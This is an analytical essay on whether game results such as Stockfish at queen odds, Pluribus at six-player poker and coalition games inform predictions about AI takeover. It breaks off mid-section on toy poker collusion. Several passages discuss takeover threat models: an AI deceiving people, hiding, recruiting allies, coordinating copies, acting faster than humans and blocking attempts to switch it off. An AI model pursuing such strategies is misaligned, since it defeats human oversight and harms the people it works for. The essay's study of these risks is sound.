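# Which multiplayer game results can inform predictions about AI versus humanity

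## How game results enter the takeover debate, and when a game is evidence

The takeover argument is that an AI much more capable than people could gain lasting control over them against their will. Nobody has seen this happen or can test it by experiment, so people on both sides of the debate look to cases where machines have already competed against humans. Games are the obvious choice because programs have beaten the best humans at chess, Go and poker, under public rules and with results that anyone can count.

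A game result is a fact about certain players under certain rules. The situation people want to predict involves states, firms, armies and possibly several AIs, and these players could change most of the rules. A game result transfers if it also holds in that situation. Only some results do, and it is hard to tell which.

### The chess dispute

Robert Miles, who makes widely watched videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He thinks it is pointless to discuss the details of the fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The blogger titotal quotes that line in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* and responds with an experiment.

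titotal is a casual player who puts his own strength at about 1100 on the Elo scale, the rating system that turns differences between players into chances of winning. The chess program Stockfish 14 stands at about 3549. Every 400 points of difference multiply the favourite's odds by ten, so a gap of 2,449 points leaves the amateur roughly one chance in $10^{2449/400}$, or one in 1.3 million. Then titotal took Stockfish's queen off the board before the first move, and lost only one game in ten. With both of the program's bishops gone he won about half the time. A missing rook was not enough: he lost some twenty games before scraping a draw, and needed about thirty more to get a win.

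He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any amount of intelligence. Humans who caught a rogue AI early might have such an advantage, since every army in the world would be on their side and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and servers. He did not claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in that war. He also conceded that the real world has secret information, new technology, and "defections and betrayal", all of which favour the more intelligent side. Chess has none of these, so its results leave out most of what one would want to know about such a war.

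The ten games now understate how well an engine can play at a handicap. Stockfish looks for the move that works best against an opponent who will reply as well as Stockfish could. When it starts without its queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so it doesn't favor the complicated positions in which an amateur would go wrong. Several commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, raised this objection, and engine developers have since proved them right. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a match in November 2025 in which an engine trained for handicap play gave up a rook in 31 slow games against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. When the engine gives up its queen in fast games, a human now needs nearly the strength of an International Master, around 2400, to break even.

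Fast games explain part of that change, since people blunder more in them. Even so, the amount of material that skill can make up for changed greatly without any change to the rules of chess, because programmers built an engine that exploits human mistakes. That amount is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation. The experiment shows only that Miles's sentence, read as a rule without exceptions, is false even in chess, where an amateur with an extra queen is a counterexample. One counterexample from any domain can refute a universal rule, but predicting how an AI would fare against the world takes much more evidence.

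Miles's argument goes beyond the grandmaster line. On Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he said that he would be sure to lose to DeepMind's Go program, but only at Go, because the board is that program's entire world. A system that acts in the world at large can anticipate and block a person's attempt to switch it off, much as it would an opponent's move. In 2025 he told the podcast host Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that if very capable systems can solve a wide range of problems, including social ones, and want something, they will probably get it. This claim covers social problems, so it is partly about persuasion and alliances, on which a chess result has no bearing.

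Chess also has only two players, whereas the takeover argument concerns one or more AIs and many states, companies and people. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, claims that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if they set out to do it. He thinks they would not need to be cleverer than people, because whoever trained the first human-level system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate with one another. titotal likewise supposes that the humans coordinate, picturing all the world's militaries united against a single machine. Both suppositions reduce the many parties to two sides.

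One LessWrong commenter objected to that step, and thought the AI would be facing "a collection of exploitable agents". Another added that a clever party with few resources would begin by making alliances, deceiving people, hiding, and gathering strength. An AI that takes on everybody at once has chosen a worse plan than a human in its place would. This seems right, but it assumes that somebody will want the AI as an ally, and will still want it once others start to worry. Whether that happens depends on how alliances work, which a two-player game cannot show.

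### Four kinds of game

The rules of a game decide whether its players can form sides. Four kinds of game come up in the debate, and writers often fail to distinguish them. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists poker, Diplomacy, Dota 2 and StarCraft in a single sentence as games that AI has "conquered", although the relationships between players in these games are quite different.

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses always add up to zero, so with only two players whatever helps one hurts the other and they have nothing to negotiate about. Games like this have a convenient mathematical property. Write $u(x,y)$ for the average amount that the first player wins when she uses strategy $x$ and her opponent uses $y$. If the game is finite and both may randomise, then

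$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v.$$

The first player can guarantee herself at least $v$ however her opponent plays, and the opponent can prevent her from getting more. Two strategies that achieve this form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. A program that has found its equilibrium strategy can secure its guarantee without any insight into its opponent. The formula also explains titotal's early success, because the program is guaranteed only $v$, which is almost certainly a loss for a player who starts without a queen. To do better, the program has to rely on its opponent making mistakes, as the newer engine does.

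Six-player poker forbids players to team up. Leaving aside the house's cut, the winnings still add up to zero, but with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average. A three-player game shows why. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, she pays each of them a dollar, and if all three match, no money moves. When everybody flips a fair coin, each player breaks even on average and nobody can do better by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose two players agree to match each other every round, choosing heads or tails with a coin flip that the third never sees. Whatever the third player chooses, she differs from them half the time and pays two dollars when she does, so she loses an average of a dollar a round.

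The two who match are a coalition, which is two or more players who coordinate their play for joint benefit. Collusion is a coalition that the rules forbid. A Nash equilibrium protects a player from opponents who deviate one at a time, but not from a coalition. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker under rules that barred the professionals from forming a coalition.

In the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, alliances form and break throughout the game. Seven players command the European powers of the years before the First World War. They talk in private, write down their moves, and reveal them all at once. Their promises are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't themselves change the payoffs. Cheap talk can still carry information, because players whose interests partly coincide may have reason to tell each other the truth. Diplomacy is also a mixed-motive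 game, meaning that players can gain by cooperating with some of their competitors. A game with three or more players can be both mixed-motive and zero-sum, as in the coin game, where two people profit from working together although the payoffs sum to zero.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and players stay on the same team throughout a match. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay by a writer who expects AI takeover, bases its argument on a game modelled on Dota 2. In the essay's example, a gain of 1,500 rating points triples the odds that a player's team will win. If a player rated 14,000, near the top of the scale, joins an otherwise even match of players rated 2,000, the 12,000-point gap makes the odds that this player's team will win about $3^8$ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The essay concludes that an AI need only be slightly and consistently better at making decisions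 than "any combination of humans" opposed to it.

A gap of 12,000 points is not slight. The bigger problem is that the essay draws a conclusion about combinations of humans from a game that doesn't test them. Each side has five players throughout, and a losing team cannot add a sixth. The essay assumes that the AI is better than any combination of humans, which is the claim in dispute.

*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* tries to account for humans combining their efforts. It considers a match in which all the world's grandmasters consult on one move a day against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and offers a bet that the program would win a hundred games before the humans won one. The bet looks safe, but chess leaves out the main reason to have allies, which is the resources they add. The grandmasters contribute only advice and still share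 sixteen pieces and one move per turn, whereas an alliance of states gains soldiers, factories and territory with each new member.

### When a result transfers

Reasoning from a game to the world is reasoning by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of such an argument. If a source domain $S$ resembles a target domain $T$ in certain known respects, and $S$ has some further feature $Q$, then $T$ plausibly has $Q$ or something like it. In this debate, $S$ is the game, $T$ is the world, and $Q$ is the result, for instance that the more skilful side won.

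The strength of an analogy depends heavily on which resemblances go into the first step. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out such arguments in two columns, one for each domain. Horizontal relations are similarities between the domains, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect things within one domain, above all as cause and effect. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises Hesse's account, a fruitful analogy matches similar parts across domains that are each held together by causal relations. Reid's list has good horizontal relations but weak vertical ones, since he had little reason to think that a moon or a spinning axis makes a planet habitable.

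titotal's extra queen has the same weakness. Across the columns the match is decent: one side is cleverer and the other has more to fight with. The vertical part is how he actually won, which was by swapping pieces. By the usual count he began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30 percent. After each side had lost its knights and bishops the count would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent, with fewer pieces left on the board for the engine's tricks. Equal losses favour the larger side. But they do so because captured pieces stay captured and no piece ever changes colour, and because the side with less cannot hide what it has. An AI that could recruit people, or build in secret, would spoil the method.

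Bartha's entry also gives John Maynard Keynes's terms for sorting the rest. Known similarities are the positive analogy, known differences are the negative analogy, and points where nobody yet knows whether the target matches the source are the neutral analogy. The real-world equivalent of a queen belongs to the neutral analogy, and titotal does not resolve it.

Statisticians face the same problem, which they call external validity, when they ask whether a trial's results in one population hold for another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) criticizes the literature on this question for consisting mainly of "threats", explanations of what may go wrong, and rarely of "licensing assumptions", the conditions that would justify carrying a result over. The paper's explanation is that researchers appear prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions.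 The debate about games has the same imbalance. One LessWrong commenter wrote that "Chess is not like the real world in important respects", and found the point almost too trivial to make. The statement is true, but it applies to every game, so it can't separate informative games from uninformative ones without specifying which differences matter for which conclusion.

Pearl and Bareinboim propose to draw the causes of a result in a diagram and mark the places where the two settings may differ. The task then is to decide, in a phrase from Bareinboim (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, whether "commonalities override differences". Some differences do little harm. Suppose a drug trial measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group $z$, and a second city differs from the first only in how old its people are. Then the effect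 in the second city is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $do(x)$ means that doctors give the treatment, $y$ is the outcome, $P$ refers to the first city and $P^*$ to the second. One keeps the effect found within each age group and adjusts for how many people fall into it. If the drug acts on the body differently in the second city, no such adjustment will rescue the result.

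Differences between games and the world seem to divide in a similar way, though nobody has numbers to put into a formula. The gap between strong amateurs and champions is a difference of degree, and ratings can account for it when predicting how a program that beat the amateurs would do against the champions. Lifting a ban on alliances, however, changes how players win or lose, as it would for the third player in the coin game.

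A game result applies to the real world only if the features that caused it also exist there, and nothing found only in the real world would reverse it. Checking the first condition requires an explanation of the result, because the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The second condition can never be fully checked, because no one can list everything that the world contains and a game leaves out. A result that fails this test doesn't make the opposite conclusion true. For example, if an AI's victory at poker turns out to depend on a ban on collusion, the victory no longer supports predictions of a takeover, but that isn't evidence against a takeover.

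Applying the test requires knowledge of the particular game and of the part of the world in question, because no formula can do it automatically. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* holds that bare analogy permits too many inferences, and that more elaborate schemes, including Hesse's and Bartha's, do not solve this problem. Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, agrees that there is no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning.

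### Results that everyone expected

A result may have a clear explanation and still be poor evidence, if both sides saw it coming. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that an AI takeover is feasible, and take someone who gives it a probability of 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. She hears that an amateur with an extra queen has beaten Stockfish. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio,

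$$\frac{P(\text{amateur wins} \mid F)}{P(\text{amateur wins} \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

An engine built for even games is likely to lose to a careful amateur after giving up its queen, whether or not AI takeover is feasible. If a reader puts the chance of that loss at 90 percent on either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and her odds that takeover is feasible stay at 1 to 4. Someone who starts at 80 percent should stay at 80. The same arithmetic applies when an AI beats another champion at another two-player game. Sceptics about takeover already accept that chess programs can be superhuman, so a new one is not evidence against their view.

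One LessWrong commenter defended titotal's experiment by arguing that if Stockfish had kept winning despite an overwhelming handicap, that would have been a reason to worry more. The defence is sound, but it also implies that the amateur's win should reduce worry only a little. Suppose the amateur had a 90 percent chance of winning if AI takeover is feasible and a 95 percent chance if it is not. A Stockfish win would then have been twice as likely if takeover is feasible (0.10/0.05), and would have raised a 20 percent estimate of feasibility to 33 percent. The amateur's win has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 (0.90/0.95), and lowers the same estimate to 19 percent.

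### Five features to compare

Game results are informative when believers and sceptics would predict different outcomes. For example, a believer might expect a much more capable player to keep winning once the others can unite against it, while a sceptic might expect the others to stop it. Such results depend on features that vary from game to game, five of which matter most for a comparison with geopolitics.

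1. Are the players free to form alliances, and to leave them? Poker bans alliances, Dota 2 fixes them before the match, and Diplomacy is largely made of them. States can ally with whom they like, though how often they have united against the strongest power is a matter for the historical record. An AI might find allies among people. People might find allies among AIs as well: titotal suggests that humans working with a less intelligent but more controllable system could defeat a cleverer rogue one.

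2. How well can the players predict and trust one another? In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy makes the question nearly irrelevant. Where alliances are possible, a player has to judge who will keep a promise and has to seem likely to keep its own. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the large number of hard-to-predict agents in real life makes the world chaotic, so that very long and intricate plans stop paying off however clever the planner is. This is a fair objection to the picture of an AI that has computed its victory fifty moves ahead. It is a weaker objection to one that reacts faster and better as events unfold, since an advantage renewed every day does not require a forecast of next year.

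3. What do the players want, and how does the game end? Chess stops at checkmate, the winner takes everything, and a player who sacrifices all his pieces for the win has lost nothing he cared about. Most states would rather be safe and prosperous than be the last one standing, and no final turn is in sight after which betrayal carries no penalty. The takeover argument supposes an ending of a kind, since it speaks of lasting control. Whether anyone could bring about such an ending is part of what the two sides dispute.

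4. Where do resources come from, and how fast do they grow? Material in chess mostly shrinks, apart from the odd promoted pawn, and chips in poker only change hands. Economies grow, and an AI that could earn money and pay for more copies of itself might start far behind and catch up. titotal's argument needs humans to act while their lead is still large. A reader who replied to titotal thought this the weak point, because a hostile AI would hardly announce itself at the moment when it was weakest.

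5. Who counts as a player, and under which rules? Chess tournaments do not let a grandmaster consult an engine. Barak and Edelman point out that people resisting an AI would use every tool they had, other AI systems among them, and so they compare long-term AI planners with humans who have AI assistance. Their comparison comes out well for humans only if the assistants stay on the human side, and Karnofsky's supposition that the AIs coordinate with one another denies exactly this. Rules about timing matter too. A chess engine waits for its opponent to move, however fast it calculates, and no such rule would hold back an AI that could act a thousand times while its opponents were making up their minds.

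## Six-player poker: how an AI beat professionals who could not team up

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Pluribus faced several opponents at once, and the rules barred them from teaming up.

Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. Players bet in four rounds, one before any shared cards appear and one after each stage. On each turn, a player can give up the hand (fold), match the highest bet so far (call) or increase it (raise). Before anyone acts, two players must put in fixed amounts, here $50 and $100. The larger amount, called the big blind, is the unit for measuring results. The pot goes to the last player who hasn't folded or, if several remain at the end, to the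 one with the best cards.

### Why an equilibrium stops protecting its player

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat that strategy on average, but it doesn't win on average either. Poker is complicated enough that opponents make mistakes against an equilibrium strategy, and with two players, the one using that strategy gains from every such mistake. Brown and Sandholm point out that the programs that had reached superhuman strength at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium, and none depended on finding an opponent's weaknesses.

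The method works for two players because pairing their strategies from different equilibria still gives an equilibrium. If each side plays a strategy that secures its guarantee, the first player wins exactly the game's value $v$ on average, and neither can gain by switching. This holds even if the two worked out their strategies separately and the game has many equilibria.

With three players it does make a difference. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring at the same time and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl choose places on a clock face, and each works out a different equilibrium. Ann's has Ann at 12, Ben at 4 and Carl at 8. Ben's has Ann at 11, Ben at 3 and Carl at 7. Carl's has Ann at 6, Ben at 10 and Carl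 at 2. Each correctly plays their part in their own equilibrium, so Ann goes to 12, Ben to 3 and Carl to 2. Ben and Carl end up one hour apart, and Carl would have done much better at half past seven.

Equilibria are also harder to find in such games. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding them even in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes one when you add a dummy player who makes no choices and whose payoff cancels out the other two players' total. As the coin game showed, even an equilibrium that everyone shares does not protect a player against a coalition. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on equilibrium as the goal and set out to build a program that beats strong humans in practice, regardless of theoretical guarantees.

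### How Pluribus chooses its bets

Hold'em has too many situations to work through one by one, so Brown and Sandholm first simplified the game. Pluribus considers between one and 14 bet sizes at any decision, although the rules allow any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000. When it plans ahead, it also treats similar hands as the same, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight.

It then learned by self-play, starting from random moves and using no records of human games. The method is Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization. In each iteration one of the six players is the learner. The program plays out a hand, goes back over every decision the learner made, and calculates what each alternative would have brought. It can do this because all six strategies are its own. For each situation $I$ and action $a$ it keeps a running total called regret:

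$$R(I,a) \leftarrow R(I,a) + v(I,a) - \sum_b \sigma(I,b)\,v(I,b).$$

Here $v(I,a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in the simulated hand, and $\sigma(I,b)$ is the probability with which the learner currently takes action $b$. The sum is therefore what the learner's present mixture of actions earns on average. The next time the situation comes up, the learner picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

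$$\sigma(I,a) = \frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(I,b),0)}.$$

Suppose a player starts by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each, and that in one hand these actions would have brought −1, 2 and 5 chips. The average is 2, so the regrets are −3, 0 and 3, and the player always raises in the next hand. This time raising loses 3 chips, while folding would have lost 1 and calling would have won 1. Compared with raising, the new regrets are 2, 4 and 0, which bring the totals to −1, 4 and 3. The player therefore calls four times in seven and raises three times in seven. Pluribus repeated this process for eight days on a single server, using about $144 worth of computing time.

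In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all these strategies converges to an equilibrium. With six players, the algorithm guarantees only that it will do as well in the long run as the best single fixed strategy chosen in hindsight, and that it will eliminate actions that are always worse than some alternative. Both guarantees apply to the training games, where copies of the program play the other five seats.

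This training produces a complete but coarse strategy that Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. Pluribus mostly follows it in the first betting round, then searches for a strategy better suited to the current hand. Chess programs search by looking some moves ahead and scoring each position they reach, but that method doesn't work here. A version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the first player writes down her choice and hides it shows why. If she looks one step ahead and assumes her opponent will choose at random, all three options score zero, so always playing rock seems as good as anything else, even though an opponent who notices will beat it by always playing paper.

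Pluribus avoids this by letting every player still in the hand, itself included, choose among four ways of continuing once the lookahead ends. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that they made these three by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and rescaling. Where the blueprint folds 20 percent of the time, the folding version folds about 56 percent of the time. A lopsided plan such as always playing rock now scores badly, because the search includes opponents who can shift to exploit it. Brown and Sandholm consider this limited lookahead the most important improvement in the program, and estimate that it cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

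Pluribus won without studying its opponents' habits, a skill many people would call central to poker. It estimates which cards an opponent may hold by assuming that the opponent plays as Pluribus itself would in the same position. It assumes this of everyone, so it would not adjust to a professional who bluffed twice as often as the rest. Brown and Sandholm chose this approach because a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn, and because the known techniques for learning an opponent's habits needed too many hands to compete with humans.

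### The two experiments

For the first experiment, Brown and Sandholm recruited 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, five at a time, against one copy of Pluribus. The program won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. If a chip were worth a dollar, that would be about $5 a hand. Facebook AI, a partner in the project, said professionals consider this "a decisive margin of victory".

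In the second experiment, one human at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The two players were Darren Elias, who held the record for World Poker Tour titles according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Chris Ferguson, who had won six World Series of Poker events. Each played 5,000 hands. Across all 10,000 hands, they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

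Brown and Sandholm tested both results with a one-tailed test, which asks only how often luck would make an equally matched program look this good. The answers were $p = 0.028$ and $p = 0.014$. That is a reasonable test of whether Pluribus makes money, but a two-sided interval is a better guide to how much it makes. For the first experiment the 95 percent interval is

$$48 \pm 1.96 \times 25 \approx -1 \text{ to } 97.$$

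The true edge over five professionals could thus be anything from zero to twice the published figure, and the two-sided $p$-value of 0.056 just misses the usual threshold for significance. The second experiment gives an interval of about 3 to 61. Luck is a poor explanation for the pooled results, since an equally matched program would do this well about once in 500 tries.

The paper's title calls the program superhuman, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The first experiment compares Pluribus with the professionals as a group. Its winnings came from them, so they lost about 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, but some of them may have been winning. The one who played the most hands won 142 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 86. Brown and Sandholm warn that the figures for individuals are too noisy to interpret, so they also cannot rule out that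 one of the 13 was better than Pluribus. There is good evidence that Pluribus was better than a typical elite professional, but it would take a great many more hands to establish that it was out of every living player's reach, as Stockfish is at chess.

Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, object that Pluribus lost chips in the published hands and came out ahead only after a statistical adjustment called AIVAT. AIVAT corrects each result for luck in the deal and in the program's own random choices, but Paterson and Sanders mistakenly describe it as a measure of how closely the program stuck to an ideal strategy. The correction averages zero by construction, so a poor estimate of the luck makes the result noisier but does not bias it. The adjustment cuts the variance by a factor of about nine. The unadjusted standard error was therefore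 around 75 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a program with a true edge of 48 thousandths would show a raw loss over 10,000 hands about one time in four. The results of Paterson and Sanders' own program swung by as much as 180 thousandths within stretches of 10,000 hands, and they conclude that a sample of that size is too small to rely on.

### Multiplayer poker since 2019

Nobody seems to have repeated the match with a stronger program. Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that he and his colleagues would "close the books on poker", which he considered finished with this milestone. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives Pluribus as the result for multiplayer poker. *CodeClash* (2025), a test in which language models write competing programs, calls poker with three or more players "far from solved". This doesn't contradict the textbook, because solving a game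 means finding an exact equilibrium, and Pluribus never had one.

Paterson and Sanders built a program to exploit human weaknesses, the opposite of Brown and Sandholm's approach. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands online for stakes of one and two cents. It won 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand after the site's fees and rebates, while the average player in the field lost 130 thousandths before rebates. This is good evidence that a machine can make money from weak players at a table of several people, but it isn't evidence about how a machine would do against strong ones.

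Most of the newer work pits language models against each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes five days of play among nine chatbots in 2025. OpenAI's o3 finished $36,691 ahead, and the chatbots generally struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, but models with very different styles placed well and none dominated. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 short tournaments together. Claude Opus 4.6 won 14 of them, compared with the roughly seven expected by chance.

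No human sat at any of these tables, so the rankings don't show how a language model would do against five professionals. Other tests used stronger opponents but only two players. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that language models lost to traditional poker algorithms and often took a different action from the one they had reasoned towards. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave newer models a library of poker skills to consult, which, according to its subtitle, brought them to expert level without training or solvers. *Game Arena* (2026) also used two players, and dealt every sequence of hands twice with the seats swapped to reduce luck. The lack of a six-player rematch with professionals probably reflects a lack of interest more than any difficulty, since a program that cost $144 to train had already beaten them.

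### How six players become two

Six players rarely all stay in a poker hand for long. Four of them have put in no money when they first see their cards, so they can fold without losing anything. A hand that would do well against one opponent is often weaker than the best of five opponents' hands, and staying in becomes expensive once somebody raises. The language models in Singla and colleagues' tournaments chose to put money in with between 15 and 32 percent of their hands. If each of six players did so a quarter of the time, independently of the others, three or more would stay in only about one hand in six.

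Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Beyond Reasoning* that a large share of hold'em hands come down to two players after the opening round. They consider it unclear how well programs like Pluribus would do if everyone stayed in. When only two players are left, the missing guarantee partly returns, because they compete for a pot that includes the others' money, and whatever one gains the other loses. Brown and Sandholm note in their supplement that solving the rest of the hand then gives an optimal strategy, if the program has correctly estimated what each player may be holding. Some of Pluribus's success against five opponents may therefore be success at two-player poker against changing opponents.

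Dewey and colleagues tested a game without this escape. In Liar's Poker, each player holds a few secret digits and bids on how often a digit occurs in all the hands combined, and everybody stays in until the end. Their program, Solly, played 100 hands of a reduced three-player version against two people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. It won 0.17 units per hand with a standard error of 0.15, statistically indistinguishable from breaking even ($p = 0.27$). The sample is tiny, and Solly had far less computing power than the big laboratories' programs, so this is weak evidence that an AI's edge shrinks when all the players remain involved. However, Pluribus's win still has no clear counterpart in a game where everyone stays in.

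### What kept the professionals apart

Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude, which poker forbids anyway. Each played under a fixed alias, so the others could study a player's habits without knowing who it was. The organisers also asked them not to try to identify each other or mention the experiment to anyone while it was running. The professionals could all tell which seat was Pluribus's, but they had no permitted way to coordinate against it.

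They had no financial reason to do so either. A professional earned $(1 + 0.005X)$ dollars per hand, where $X$ was his own luck-adjusted win rate in thousandths of a big blind, limited to the range from −120 to 120, so his pay could vary from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand. Anyone who sacrificed chips to hurt Pluribus would have lowered his own pay. The five professionals' total pay over 10,000 hands was fixed at $50,000, an average of $1 per player per hand, however Pluribus did. As a group they had nothing to gain financially from beating it, whereas people facing an AI takeover would all have a great deal to gain from stopping it.

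Each player also started every hand with $10,000, so nobody could build on a lead or go broke. The professionals had to play without software.

In the second experiment, the copies of Pluribus could not team up against the human because each played the same fixed strategy without any information about who sat in the other seats. The experiment therefore did not test how a human would do against copies of one AI that recognised each other and acted together.

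Under these conditions Pluribus kept its edge against five professionals. They did not wear it down by outnumbering it, because each had as much reason to take chips from the other four as from Pluribus. An edge in skill can survive more opponents when each plays for himself. Someone who expects an AI to outmanoeuvre many states or companies that remain rivals can fairly cite poker in support. But we can't infer from the 48 thousandths how Pluribus would have done if two of the professionals had been free to show each other their cards.

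## What happens to the best player when the others may collude

In some games, the outcome depends entirely on which players form an alliance. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl have 100 dollars to divide, and any division that two of them vote for takes effect. Ann and Ben can take 50 each and leave Carl with nothing. Carl can then offer Ben 60 and keep 40, which both of them prefer. Ann can then win Carl over by offering him 50.

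No division can end this bidding. The shares add up to 100, so somebody, say Ann, has a positive share $x$. Ben and Carl can then vote together to take Ann's share and gain $x/2$ each. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can overturn, and in this game it is empty.

Suppose Carl has worked out every possible offer and reply. He still can't guarantee himself more than the worst player can, which is zero, because Ann and Ben can vote for an even split between themselves without listening to him.

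Carl's abilities may still affect how often he is in the winning pair. If pairs form at random and split the money evenly, each player is in the winning pair two times in three and averages about 33. Carl would get 50 if the others always wanted him as a partner and nothing if they always shut him out. Persuasiveness could raise his average, and a reputation for being too clever could lower it.

### A team against one opponent

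Skill matters much more in poker than in voting on 100 dollars, so poker is a better test of how much an alliance helps against someone who plays well. Researchers study this with adversarial team games, in which a team with a shared goal faces a single opponent and wins whatever the opponent loses. *Ex ante coordination in team games*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues, gives several examples: poker players who gang up on a victim and share the winnings, the two defenders at bridge, armies that cannot talk during a battle, and companies that rig an auction where talking during the bidding is illegal.

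Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three levels of coordination. At the lowest, each member chooses alone. At the next, the members agree on a plan before the game but cannot talk once it starts. At the highest, they can also tell each other during play what they have seen and what to do about it. At every level, the team's guaranteed value is

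$$v = \max_{\mu}\,\min_{y}\; u(\mu, y).$$

Here $\mu$ is the team's joint strategy, $y$ is the opponent's strategy, and $u$ is what the team wins on average. The team picks the strategy that does best against the most damaging reply. The levels differ only in which strategies $\mu$ the team can choose from. Members who choose alone must randomise independently. Members with a plan can let one secret random draw decide what all of them do, and members who can talk can also act on what their partners have seen. Each level includes everything possible at the level below, so

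$$v_{\text{alone}} \le v_{\text{plan}} \le v_{\text{talk}}.$$

The coin game, in which the odd one out pays each of the others a dollar, shows how partners can gain by planning together. If two partners choose separately, the most they can guarantee is to break even on average, which they can do by each flipping a coin. If they both follow one secret coin flip, they win an average of a dollar a round between them. Talking during the round would add nothing, because everyone chooses at once and nobody has private information to share.

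One of Celli and Gatti's examples separates all three levels. In everyday terms, an opponent hides behind one of $m$ doors. One team member sees which door but cannot act. The others each pick a door without seeing one another's choices, and the team wins only if they all pick the right one. With ten doors and two searchers, the chance of winning is 1 in 100 if the searchers choose independently and 1 in 10 if they agree beforehand to try the same random door. They always win if the watcher can tell them where to look. With $m$ doors, these chances are $1/m^2$, $1/m$ and 1, so the ratio between the chances of a team that can communicate and one that cannot grows without limit as doors are added.

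This is a worst case, and Celli and Gatti also measured the loss in randomly generated games. In three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, a team that can talk during play can in theory guarantee itself more than 45 times as much as a team that can only plan beforehand. In the random games, it guaranteed itself less than twice as much on average. But random games were likely to give a mild result. Their payoffs lay between 0 and 1, so a ratio of 45 would require a plan that guaranteed the team less than 1/45, and random payoffs will seldom produce that. In a real conflict, the opponent chooses what to hide and from whom, and would look for situations where being unable to talk hurts the team most.

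If team members can communicate without restriction, the game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, as Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*. In the chess essay, titotal pictures all the world's armies united against one machine, which makes sense if the armies can communicate that freely.

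In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which side has to commit to its strategy first, but a badly coordinated team can do much better by committing second. Suppose the third player in the coin game has to commit first, and the partners know that she will flip a fair coin. They can both choose heads and win a dollar a round on average, and she can't reduce that loss by committing to a different strategy. If the partners have to commit first and have no shared coin, they can guarantee only zero.

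### What two colluders win at toy poker

In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (2021), Farina, Celli and colleagues calculated how much two colluders can win from a third player in several small poker games. The colluders agree on a plan beforehand and can then communicate only through their open play, for instance by using a certain bet to signal a certain card. The third player knows their plan, though not how their random draws turn out, and makes the best possible reply, so more skill at poker would not reduce her losses.

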